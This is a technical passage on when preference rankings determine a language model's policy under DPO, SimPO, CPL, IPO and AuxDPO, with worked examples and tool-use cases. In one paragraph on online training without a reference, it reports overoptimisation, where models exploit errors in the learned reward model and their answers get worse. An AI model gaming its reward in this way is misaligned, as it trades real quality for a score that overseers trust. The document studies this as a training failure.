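In the theorem of Zou and colleagues, the score is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy to a known reference over the complete trajectory. Training methods often change this score, and someone studying a finished model may know neither $\beta$ nor the reference. With a different score, the rankings may no longer determine the policy, or they may determine a policy other than the target.

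### An unknown β or reference

Suppose we know the exact ranking probabilities and the reference but not $\beta$. Let $o(\tau)$ again be the odds that $\tau$ ranks above a fixed trajectory. Putting any positive number $b$ in place of $\beta$ in the recovery formula gives a policy that fits:

$$\pi_b(\tau) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, o(\tau)^{1/b}.$$

The rankings are therefore consistent with a one-parameter family of policies. In the four-trajectory example, the policy is close to the reference when $b$ is very large and almost always produces D when $b$ is close to zero.

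One more fact about the policy can determine $b$. D has the highest score, so its probability falls steadily as $b$ rises and is 20% only at $b = 1$. Knowing that C has probability 30% is not enough, because this is true both at $b = 1$ and at about $b = 0.2$, where D has 64%.

This ambiguity affects anyone trying to recover an existing policy from its rankings. It matters less to a developer training on human preferences, because the developer chooses $\beta$. The family then consists of the target policies for the same rewards under different KL penalties.

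Not knowing the reference is worse. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every trajectory a positive probability, and define

$$\mu(\tau) = \frac{\pi(\tau)\, o(\tau)^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_{\tau'} \pi(\tau')\, o(\tau')^{-1/\beta}}.$$

$\pi$ gives exactly the observed ranking probabilities when $\mu$ is its reference, so the rankings do not rule out any of these policies. For example, a policy that produces A, B, C and D equally often fits the rankings if the reference gives them probabilities 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12.

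Using an approximate reference $\mu$ in place of the true reference $\pi_{\text{old}}$ multiplies each recovered probability by $\mu/\pi_{\text{old}}$ before renormalisation. If $\mu$ overstates D's probability relative to the other trajectories by a factor of two, so does the recovered policy, for any $\beta$.

### Scores divided by length

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced a variant of DPO that uses no reference policy. Its score is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token,

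$$s(\tau) = \frac{\beta}{|\tau|} \log \pi(\tau \mid x),$$

where $|\tau|$ is the number of tokens in the trajectory.

Equal rankings still force equal policies. If $\pi$ and $\pi'$ have the same ranking probabilities, their scores differ by a constant $C$. Multiplying by $|\tau|/\beta$ and exponentiating gives

$$\pi(\tau \mid x) = \pi'(\tau \mid x)\, e^{C|\tau|/\beta}.$$

The leftover factor now grows or shrinks with length, so it does not cancel as a common multiplier would. But $C$ must still be zero, because the trajectory probabilities under each policy sum to one. If $C$ were positive, every trajectory would be more probable under $\pi$ than under $\pi'$, and the probabilities under $\pi$ would sum to more than one. If $C$ were negative, they would sum to less than one.

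The policy recovered from a given reward, however, is not the target. Setting the score equal to the reward plus a constant gives

$$\pi(\tau \mid x) = e^{|\tau|\,(R(x,\tau) + C)/\beta},$$

with $C$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The reward in the exponent is multiplied by the length, and the reference is absent. Suppose only two trajectories are possible, one of one token and one of two tokens, and their rewards are equal. If $q$ is the probability of the shorter one, the longer one has probability $q^2$, and $q + q^2 = 1$ gives 62% and 38% for every $\beta$. The target policy would simply be the reference, since there is nothing to gain by moving away from it.

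Omitting the reference has a larger effect when every string of tokens is possible. If all strings have the same reward, the recovered policy chooses each token, including the end-of-text token, uniformly from the vocabulary, since this gives every string the same average log-probability per token. The output would be gibberish, while the target would still be the reference.

Dividing by length does help in practice. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the score gap was negative when the preferred answer was shorter. The trained model's likelihoods also became much more correlated with length, and the model tended to generate longer answers. With the division, the average gap was positive regardless of the difference in length.

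SimPO also requires the winner's score to lead by a margin $\gamma$, using $1/(1 + e^{-(s_w - s_l - \gamma)})$ as the probability of the observed result. The probabilities of the two possible results then sum to less than one, so this is no longer a ranking model. With $\gamma = 1$, the best-fitting score gap is 1.20 instead of 0.69 for a 2-to-1 preference, and 2.15 instead of 1.39 for a 4-to-1 preference. If A is preferred to B by 2 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, the Bradley-Terry model implies 4 to 1 for A over C. But two gaps of 1.20 add up to 2.40, while the best fit for 4 to 1 is 2.15. No policy fits all three pairs, so the minimiser depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

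Çağatan and Akgün (2025) give SimPO a theoretical basis in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus of $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{R/\alpha}$, so the reward equals $\alpha \log \pi$ plus a constant. Substituting this reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives SimPO's loss without the length division or the margin, which they call "post-hoc empirical modifications". Their appendix adapts DPO's uniqueness proofs to the score $\alpha \log \pi$ alone. The policy is still unique when this score is divided by length, as shown above, but it no longer maximises reward plus the entropy bonus.

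### Training online without a reference

Çağatan and Akgün then tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty when a model trains on its own samples. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, adding $-(\beta/|\tau|)\log\pi(\tau)$ to the output of a learned reward model. A standard policy gradient treats this sum as a fixed number for each sample, so it stops changing the policy only when the sum is the same for every trajectory. SimPO without a margin satisfies the same condition at its optimum. So in theory, the online and offline methods have the same end point if the learned reward is correct.

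In practice, the online method often failed through overoptimisation, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model and its answers get worse. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, all three models overoptimised with the entropy bonus, while training with a KL penalty was stable. At $10^{-7}$, the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models trained stably. The 2.8-billion model still overoptimised with every entropy coefficient, even at half that rate, and never beat the supervised model it started from. The 1-billion model did about as well at $10^{-7}$ with the entropy coefficient set to zero, so its gains did not come from the bonus.

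Çağatan and Akgün attribute the collapse to the missing reference policy. A KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference, which pulls it back. An entropy bonus instead grows as sampled answers become less probable, so it can reward further drift. Reversing the bonus's sign prevented the collapse of the 1-billion-parameter model at $10^{-6}$ but did not prevent that of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, so the bonus cannot be the whole explanation. Each setting was run only once, so the odd ordering of the three model sizes may be partly due to chance.

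Offline SimPO also overoptimised on the 1-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, with every margin tested, and performed much better at $2 \times 10^{-7}$. Its reported success therefore depends partly on small steps and on comparing only answers in the data, neither of which is part of the identifiability argument.

### Scores for tool selection only

AutoTool's ranking phase masks everything except the tool-selection steps. If $a_i$ is the text of selection $i$ and $h_i$ is everything before it, the corresponding log-ratio score is

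$$s_{\text{sel}}(\tau) = \beta \sum_i \log \frac{\pi(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid h_i)}.$$

The rankings of all trajectories can determine the selection probabilities $\pi(a_i \mid h_i)$. If two policies have the same ranking probabilities, then across trajectories that are identical up to their last selection, the policies' probabilities for that selection differ by a common factor. This factor must be 1 because each policy's probabilities sum to one. The last selection can then be removed from the score, and the same argument applies to the one before it.

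The rankings give no information about the masked text. Suppose a model picks a code tool 80% of the time after careful reasoning and 30% of the time after careless reasoning. A policy that reasons carefully 90% of the time then picks code 75% of the time overall, while one that reasons carefully only 10% of the time picks it 35% of the time. Each trajectory has the same selection score under both policies, so the rankings don't even determine how often the model uses each tool.

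This score also cannot recover the target. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose the reference reasons carefully half the time and then picks either of two tools with equal probability. The reward is 1 for the right tool after careful reasoning and 0 otherwise. The target raises the probability of careful reasoning from 50% to 65%, and after careful reasoning it picks the right tool 73% of the time. Under the target, the selection score is 0.38 for the right tool after careful reasoning, −0.62 for the wrong tool after careful reasoning, and 0 for either tool after careless reasoning. The right tool after careful reasoning should score 1 higher than a careless trajectory, because their rewards differ by 1, but it scores only 0.38 higher.

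The missing part of the gap comes from the masked reasoning. Minimising a DPO loss on selection scores would compensate for it by changing the selection probabilities. If the pairs came from the reference, the minimiser would pick the right tool after careful reasoning only 68% of the time. Comparing only trajectories with identical reasoning would avoid this distortion, but Zou and colleagues' eight rollouts per question are complete trajectories, each with its own reasoning.

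A further problem is that even exact selection probabilities for the 460 training tools would not determine those for the 886 new tools. If the model's selection vector is $e$, it picks tool $j$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\kappa \lVert e - e_j \rVert^2}$, where $e_j$ is the tool's own fixed vector and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The log-odds between tools $j$ and $k$ are $2\kappa\, e \cdot (e_j - e_k)$ plus a term that does not depend on $e$. The training tools therefore give at most 459 independent equations for $e$, which has thousands of entries. AutoTool's good results with new tools must come from how the network generalises, which the theorem does not cover.

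### Scores for parts of a trajectory

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, also add up log-probabilities over part of a trajectory, but leave no gaps. Their method (CPL) compares segments, which are runs of consecutive states and actions that can start anywhere. The score of a segment is

$$s(\sigma) = \sum_t \delta^t\, \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\delta$ discounts later actions and $\alpha$ is again the weight of an entropy bonus.

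Hejna and colleagues justify this score by assuming that raters prefer the segment with less regret, meaning that its actions fall less far short of the best available. Most methods assume instead that raters prefer the segment with more total reward. Suppose a robot earns a reward only on reaching a goal, and neither of two segments gets there. Their rewards are equal even if one moves towards the goal and the other away from it, but their regrets differ. With an entropy bonus, an action's negative regret equals $\alpha$ times its log-probability under the optimal policy, so these raters would judge segments by exactly this score.

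Hejna and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons recover this optimal policy. Their proof sums over a segment's last action as if its weight were 1, which is correct only without discounting. The result still holds with discounting, because comparing segments that differ only in their last action determines that action's probabilities up to a common factor, as with the last tool selection.

Comparing segments from different states can also determine the temperature $\alpha$, which has the same role as $\beta$. For segments of one action, keeping the same ranking probabilities with half the true temperature would require squaring every action probability and multiplying the results by one constant shared by all states. Suppose the action probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 in one state and 0.9 and 0.1 in another. Their squares sum to 0.50 and 0.82, so no shared constant can make both sums equal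 one. With whole trajectories for one prompt, only one set of probabilities has to sum to one, so a suitable constant exists and $\beta$ remains undetermined.

With finite data, the comparisons again leave many policies tied. Hejna and colleagues break the ties by giving the losing segment less weight, which favours policies that assign high probability to actions in the data. On simulated robot tasks with regret-based labels, CPL beat earlier methods in five of six environments when each segment appeared in one comparison. With real human preferences, CPL scored 109 against 89 for the next-best method on data from a simulated hopping robot, but 48 against 77 on data from a walking one. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking labels may not follow the regret model, since one person produced them using rules planned in advance.

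### Random tool results

A search engine or another person in a conversation can respond differently to the same message. The probabilities of these responses cancel in the log-ratio, so rankings can still distinguish any two real policies, but the closed-form target may not be a real policy.

Consider a model that can take only one action, a tool call whose result is good or bad with equal probability. The rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The formula for the target gives the good result a probability of

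$$\frac{0.5\,e}{0.5\,e + 0.5} \approx 0.73.$$

A ranking model based on the rewards places the good result first 73% of the time. No policy can match this, because a policy doesn't control the coin. The only possible policy has a log-ratio score of zero for both trajectories, so its ranking model places each first half the time, and training cannot remove the difference.

The mistake is harmless when there is only one action, but it can distort the choice between several. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that the trajectory formula treats the agent as having some control over its environment, with a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. An action with a small chance of a very high reward then looks better than it is, which leads to risk-seeking behaviour.

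The correct optimum requires working backwards from the end, as Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, do for models that use tools. Let $h$ be the history so far, $a$ the model's next action and $o$ the tool's response. The value $Q$ of a final action is its reward. Before that,

$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[V(h,a,o)\big], \qquad V(h) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)\, e^{Q(h,a)/\beta},$$

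$$\pi(a \mid h) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)\, e^{(Q(h,a) - V(h))/\beta}.$$

The calculation uses an ordinary average over tool results. Over the model's own choices, it uses an average of exponentials, which gives more weight to high values. The coin's outcome is a tool result, so the coin call is worth 0.5. The trajectory formula uses the average of exponentials for the coin as well, which gives the call a value of 0.62.

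The model now chooses between this call and a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.55. The reference picks each action with probability 0.5, and $\beta = 0.1$. The table gives the probability of the risky call at the minimiser of each loss when samples come from the reference and scores are computed from the model's own tokens.

| Method | Probability of the risky call |
|---|---|
| Correct optimum | 38% |
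| Closed-form trajectory target | 98% |
| GVPO | 38% |
| DPO | 38% |
| AutoTool's Equation 8, eight samples per set | 90% |

Equation 8 favours the risky call because it exponentiates $R/\beta$ for each trajectory, so one lucky result gets nearly all the target share in its set. GVPO fits the average reward of each action. This is correct here but may not be when the model makes further choices after seeing a random result. DPO's minimiser is slightly wrong, and its error grows with the rewards. If the rewards and $\beta$ were both ten times as large, the correct probability would still be 38%, but DPO would give 50%. This is because raters would almost always prefer the good result to the safe action and the safe action to the bad result, so each action would win about half the time.

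Xiong and colleagues show exactly what the log-ratio score leaves out. At the correct optimum, the reward of a trajectory is

$$R(x,\tau) = s_\pi(\tau \mid x) + V(x) + \sum_i \big[V(h_{i+1}) - Q(h_i, a_i)\big],$$

where $h_{i+1}$ is the history after the tool's response to action $a_i$. The middle term is the same for all trajectories of a prompt and cancels in comparisons. The last sum measures luck, the amount by which each result was better or worse than its average. In the coin example, the good result's reward of 1 consists of a score of 0, a value of 0.5 and luck of 0.5.

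If the history determines each tool result, the luck term is zero and the closed-form target is a real policy. Xiong and colleagues rely on this for mathematics with a code interpreter, since the same code normally gives the same output. Their version of DPO sums the log-ratios of everything the model writes and masks only the tool's output, which loses nothing. With this approach, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K's grade-school problems and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set.

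Randomness in the model's own choices does not cause the problem. *VAR RL Done Right* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator that draws each picture as a series of increasingly fine grids, with no outside tool. Each state is the grids drawn so far, so the value of a partial image is $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[e^{R/\beta}]$ over its possible completions, which the paper estimates by sampling two of them. The same estimate applied to the coin would again give the incorrect value of 0.62.

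For tools with random outputs, Xiong and colleagues propose training a second network to estimate the values $V$ and subtracting the estimated luck from each comparison, but they leave this to future work. Raters who judged by regret would make this correction themselves, because regret compares an action's value before its result is known with that of the best alternatives. CPL's score is therefore still correct in random environments, as long as raters do not penalise a good decision for a bad result.

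## When the preference model or the policy class is wrong

The uniqueness results for DPO and related objectives assume that some policy reproduces the raters' preferences exactly and that the network can represent it. When either assumption fails, training can only find the closest match, which depends on how often each pair of trajectories appears in the data. Two data sets from the same raters can therefore lead to different policies.

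### Preferences that no scores reproduce

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. This can happen if they judge each pair by a different criterion, such as accuracy for one and brevity for another. In the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds are differences between scores, so they must sum to zero around the cycle. Here each is about 0.85 and they sum to 2.54, so no scores can reproduce these preferences.

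Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition for a perfect fit. Each trajectory must have a positive number $h$ such that, for every pair in the data,

$$\frac{P(\tau \text{ above } \tau')}{P(\tau' \text{ above } \tau)} = \frac{h(\tau)}{h(\tau')}.$$

The score is then $\log h$. With finitely many trajectories, such an $h$ exists exactly when the odds around every closed loop of comparisons multiply to 1. In the cycle, they multiply to $(7/3)^3 \approx 12.7$. Preferences can also violate this condition without forming a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the order is consistent, but under Plackett-Luce the first two preferences imply that A beats C about 69% of the time.

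Comparisons can reveal that the preference model is wrong only if they form a loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. Comparing every trajectory with one fixed trajectory creates no loop, and neither does comparing a single pair. A data set with one pair per prompt therefore can't show whether the raters' preferences for each prompt follow the model.

Pukdee and colleagues also prove that the model fits whenever the chosen and rejected answers in a pair are statistically independent, given the prompt. They suggest treating strong dependence as a warning of misfit, for example when an annotator writes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. This warning is weak, because the model can fit even when the answers are completely dependent. If raters compare the only two possible answers to a prompt, the winner determines the loser, but the model still fits any preference probability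 strictly between 0 and 1.

When no exact fit exists, training minimises a weighted average of errors. Let $p$ be the raters' probability of preferring $\tau$ to $\tau'$, $q_\theta$ the probability implied by the policy's scores, and $w$ the pair's share of all comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues show that the average Bradley-Terry loss is a constant plus a positive multiple of

$$\sum_{\{\tau,\tau'\}} w(\tau,\tau')\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tau,\tau') \,\big\|\, q_\theta(\tau,\tau')\big),$$

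where each KL divergence is between two coin flips. If an exact fit exists, every term can be zero and the weights do not matter. Otherwise, training accepts larger errors on rare pairs to reduce the errors on common ones.

The effect on the policy can be extreme. The next table gives the DPO minimiser for the 70% cycle with $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference over A, B and C. In the last three rows, one pair supplies 80% of the comparisons and the other two supply 10% each.

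| Most common pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all equally common | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A and B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| B and C | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| C and A | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The raters are the same in every row. With equal weights, the policy is also the one that completely indifferent raters would produce.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the result on synthetic preferences among 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no scores fitted them exactly, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the best-fitting ones, with typical errors of 0.10 for the original preferences and 0.07 for the altered ones. The predicted preferences were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data. More comparisons bring the learned scores closer to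 the best fit but cannot remove the error in the best fit itself.

### What chosen and rejected answers contribute

For independent chosen and rejected answers, the DPO minimiser has a simple formula. If $p_w$ is the distribution of chosen answers and $p_l$ that of rejected ones, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(\tau) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau) \left(\frac{p_w(\tau)}{p_l(\tau)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

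When rejected answers are drawn from the reference, the policy reproduces the distribution of the chosen answers at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, it raises the ratio of the chosen and reference densities to the tenth power.

Pan and colleagues' formula assumes that the winner and loser are independent. Pukdee and colleagues' result implies that a Bradley-Terry model always fits such data, so the formula does not cover cyclic preferences, although Pan and colleagues present it as valid whether or not preferences follow that model. The formula is also only approximate for ordinary preference data, where a rater labels two samples from the reference, because the labels make the winner and loser dependent. In the four-trajectory example with $\beta = 1$, it gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.19, while the true minimiser is the target, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

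Pan and colleagues found that the chosen answers mattered more than the rejected ones in their experiments. They sorted five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt by quality and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings. When they always used the best answer as the chosen one, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%, whichever answer they used as the rejected one. The win rate varied more when they always rejected the worst answer, rising from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen answer improved. The formula alone does not explain this difference, since halving $p_l$ for an answer has the same effect as doubling $p_w$.

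The effect of the rejected answers can change if they come from the policy in training. Suppose the chosen answers stay fixed. At a stable point $p_l = \pi$, and solving the formula for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}\; p_w(\tau)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponents are 0.09 for the reference and 0.91 for the chosen answers, so DPO comes close to imitating the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues reach the same conclusion by approximating the gradient. On UltraFeedback, this version of DPO had a 37.6% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone.

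### How sampling changes the order

Sampling can change which trajectory ends up with the highest score, as well as the sizes of the gaps. Suppose both trajectories in each pair are independent samples from a distribution $\mu$. From the gradient formula in Calandriello and colleagues, the DPO loss is at its minimum when, for every $\tau$,

$$\sum_{\tau'} \mu(\tau')\, q_\theta(\tau,\tau') = \sum_{\tau'} \mu(\tau')\, p(\tau,\tau').$$

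The left side is the win rate against $\mu$ that the policy's scores predict for $\tau$, and the right side is the actual win rate. The predicted rate is the same increasing function of the score for every trajectory, so DPO's scores rank trajectories by their actual win rates. IPO, which replaces DPO's log-odds with bounded targets, produces the same order because its scores are the win rates plus a constant. This order is the same for every $\mu$ if preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, but otherwise it can depend on $\mu$.

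For example, suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. If all three are equally common opponents, B still has a higher win rate than A, 63% to 53%, because it beats C so often. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, IPO gives B a probability of 71% and DPO gives it 99%. A has the higher win rate only if C makes up less than one ninth of the opponents.

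*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that under IPO, for any number of responses above two, there are consistently ordered preferences for which the choice of $\mu$ can move the best response to any rank except last. For other such preferences, no $\mu$ that includes every response reproduces the raters' order. The paper also shows that IPO always preserves the order if, whenever raters prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as strongly as in each of those two comparisons. Bradley-Terry preferences meet this condition, but the example does not, since A beats C less often than B does.

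If raters have an overall favourite, some $\mu$ always puts it first. But no single $\mu$ does this for all possible preferences, so a developer would have to learn something about the preferences before choosing how to sample.

One way to adapt $\mu$ is to sample from the policy being trained, as online IPO does. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the optimum of online IPO is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, where each is rewarded for winning comparisons and penalized for KL divergence from the reference. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to another policy. In the example, the equilibrium policy produces A 54% of the time, B 41% and C 5%. A comes first because the policy rarely produces C, so beating C adds little to B's win rate.

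But repeated rounds of training can fail to converge. Chen and colleagues analyse a process that solves the IPO problem exactly, draws the next comparisons from the new policy, and repeats. With a fixed uniform reference and a three-way cycle in which each option beats the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, the equal-probability policy is unstable when $\beta < a/\sqrt{3}$. For the 70% cycle this threshold is 0.115, so at the common setting $\beta = 0.1$ the policy would keep circling among A, B and C. Resetting the reference to the latest policy after each round makes the process unstable for every $\beta$.

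Chen and colleagues also simulated the process on preferences built from human ratings in the HelpSteer data set, using four responses per prompt. Oscillations appeared broadly across 118 cyclic cases and grew with stronger updates or a faster-moving reference. The cycles came partly from comparing each pair of responses on a randomly chosen criterion, so the simulations don't show how common cycles are among real raters. The simulations also updated a list of four probabilities instead of training a language model.

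Online DPO and online IPO differ even when a Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. With two trajectories, any preference $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 fits, and the score gap is

$$\text{DPO: } \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{IPO: } p - \tfrac12.$$

Neither gap depends on how often the policy produces each trajectory, so online sampling does not make them equal. They are equal only at $p = \tfrac12$ (Calandriello and colleagues, Theorem F.6). If $p = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference makes both trajectories equally probable, IPO gives the preferred trajectory odds of 20 to 1, while DPO gives it odds of about a million to 1. In a symmetric three-way cycle with a uniform reference, no Bradley-Terry model fits, yet the uniform policy is stationary for both methods. The methods therefore disagree because DPO uses log-odds and IPO uses probabilities, not because the Bradley-Terry model fails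 to fit.

### Networks too limited to represent the target

Even perfect Bradley-Terry preferences do not guarantee the right policy if the network cannot represent it. Convergence proofs often assume that it can. For example, *Beyond RLHF* (2025) assumes that the target is among the candidate policies when it proves that the KL error of three training methods shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

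*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) drops this assumption. A network with $d$ parameters can produce only a $d$-dimensional family of log-ratio scores, while the rewards of all possible responses form a space with far more dimensions. Here some policy fits the preferences exactly, but the network can't represent it. DPO therefore selects the scores in the family that best fit the raters' preferences, with fit again measured by KL divergence and weighted by the number of comparisons.

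They illustrate the consequences with three responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference makes them equally probable, and the policy has a single parameter $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1)}{e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta} + 1}.$$

Raising $\theta$ makes A more probable and B less probable relative to C, so no value of $\theta$ can raise both above C, although both have higher rewards than C. Raters mostly prefer A to C, so if nearly all comparisons are between these two, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit those preferences. This lowers the probability of B, the best response. The table gives the numbers for $\beta = 1$.

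| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Target, which the network cannot represent | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 2.58 |
| Best available policy for the training goal $J$ | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |
| DPO, 98% of comparisons between A and C | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |

With the unbalanced data, DPO reverses the raters' preference for B over A and leaves the average reward below that of the untrained model. This happens at the exact minimum of the loss, with unlimited comparisons of every pair, so missing data and poor optimisation cannot be the cause, although they can cause likelihood displacement. The reference policy also covers all three responses equally, so full coverage does not prevent the failure.

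Directly maximising $J$ cannot reduce the average reward in this way, provided that the reward is correct and training finds the maximum. The reference is an available policy with no KL penalty, so the best policy must have at least as high a value of $J$. Its average reward must therefore exceed the reference's by at least its KL penalty.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a free number $\delta(\tau)$ to the score of each response, so that the scores can fit preferences that the policy alone cannot. Left unrestricted, these numbers could explain all the data without any change in the policy. They must therefore satisfy

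$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\delta(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\big] = 0,$$

where the gradient is taken at the reference policy's parameters. For small policy changes, adding such a $\delta$ to the reward does not affect which available policy is best.

In the example, the gradients for A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires $\delta(A) = \delta(B)$. Subtracting C's reward from all three leaves rewards of 1, 2 and 0. With $\delta(C) = 0$, an exact fit requires $\beta\theta + \delta(A) = 1$ and $-\beta\theta + \delta(A) = 2$, so $\delta(A) = 1.5$ and $\theta = -0.5/\beta$, regardless of how often each pair appears. AuxDPO therefore moves the policy in the right direction even when A and C dominate the data.

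The correction is exact only in the limit of large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to the reference. At $\beta = 1$, AuxDPO gives $\theta = -0.5$, while the best value is about $-1$. AuxDPO's average reward is 2.20, which is higher than DPO's in either row of the table but below the best achievable reward of 2.42.

Enforcing the condition strictly on real data could turn AuxDPO back into DPO. AuxDPO has one free number for each answer in the data, and a language model usually has far more parameters than the data have answers. The answers' gradients may then be linearly independent, so that only $\delta = 0$ satisfies the sampled version of the condition. Gopalan and colleagues use a penalty instead, which leaves the numbers some freedom, but their theorem does not cover this case.

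AuxDPO did well in tests. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When it was trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, it reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. Another test used RewardBench 2 to measure how often models gave the preferred answer a higher score. For Qwen3-0.6B trained on UltraFeedback, this accuracy fell by 8% with DPO and rose by 18% with AuxDPO, relative to the untrained model. However, IPO gained slightly more than AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. These results support using AuxDPO, but they do not show that it works by correcting the misfit, because the comparisons do not include the best policy each network could represent.

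### What training tools reveal about new tools

Two networks with different parameters can have the same policy. The difference in parameters is harmless as long as the prompts and tools stay the same, but the networks may choose differently when new tools become available.

AutoTool's selection step, for example, favours tools whose embeddings, fixed vectors computed from their names and descriptions, lie close to the model's selection vector $e$. The log-odds between tools $j$ and $k$ depend on $e$ only through $2\kappa\, e \cdot (e_j - e_k)$. Replacing $e$ by $e + v$ therefore leaves the probabilities of all the training tools unchanged if and only if $v \cdot (e_j - e_k) = 0$ for every pair of them. So matching the selection probabilities determines $e$ only up to adding a vector perpendicular to all these differences.

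The 460 training tools fix at most 459 dimensions in this way. If $e$ has 4,096 entries, a common size for models with about 8 billion parameters, at least 3,637 dimensions remain free.

Adding $v$ changes the log-odds of a new tool $u$ against any training tool $j$ by $2\kappa\, v \cdot (e_u - e_j)$. This change is zero for every permitted $v$ only if $e_u - e_j$ is a linear combination of the training differences. The vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so the differences between one tool's vector and those of the other 1,345 could all be linearly independent. If they are, then for any choice of log-odds for the 886 new tools, some $v$ produces them without changing the relative probabilities of the training tools.

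For example, let $\kappa = 1$, and put two training tools at $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$. Any vector $e = (0.5, y)$ gives them equal probabilities of being chosen. If a new tool is added at $(0.5, 1)$, its probability of being chosen is 19% when $y = 0$, 93% when $y = 2$ and 0.4% when $y = -2$.

The theorem of Zou and colleagues does not remove this freedom. Their policy depends on the list of available tools as well as the question, so a longer list is a different input. Two policies that gave the same ranking probabilities for the new list would have to be equal there too, but the training data contain no rankings that use the new tools.

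Even so, AutoTool performed well with new tools. The Qwen3-8B version, using only the 886 unseen tools, scored 77.9% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and 84.3% on the medical questions of MedQA, neither of which was in its training data. ReTool, a 32-billion-parameter system trained to use code, scored 71.5% and 64.7%, and the search system Search-R1 scored 36.2% and 73.5%. The comparison leaves out Qwen3-8B without AutoTool on these two benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much of the result comes from tool selection.

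Zou and colleagues also report that AutoTool relied largely on unseen tools in runs that ended with a correct answer. But unseen tools make up 66% of the set, so a model picking tools at random would use them about two thirds of the time.

The shared embedding space may help explain how AutoTool generalises to new tools. If a new search engine's description resembles that of a training tool, their embeddings are probably close. The difference $e_u - e_j$ is then small, and the two tools have similar probabilities unless $e$ is very long. The model also reads the new tool's description in its prompt and writes a reason before choosing. Training on such reasons increased successful tool calls by 13.5%. Many of the 1,346 tools may also be interchangeable, since they fall into three broad groups for code, search and images. Measuring accuracy on unseen tools at different distances from the nearest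 training tool would help show how far the generalisation extends beyond close substitutes.
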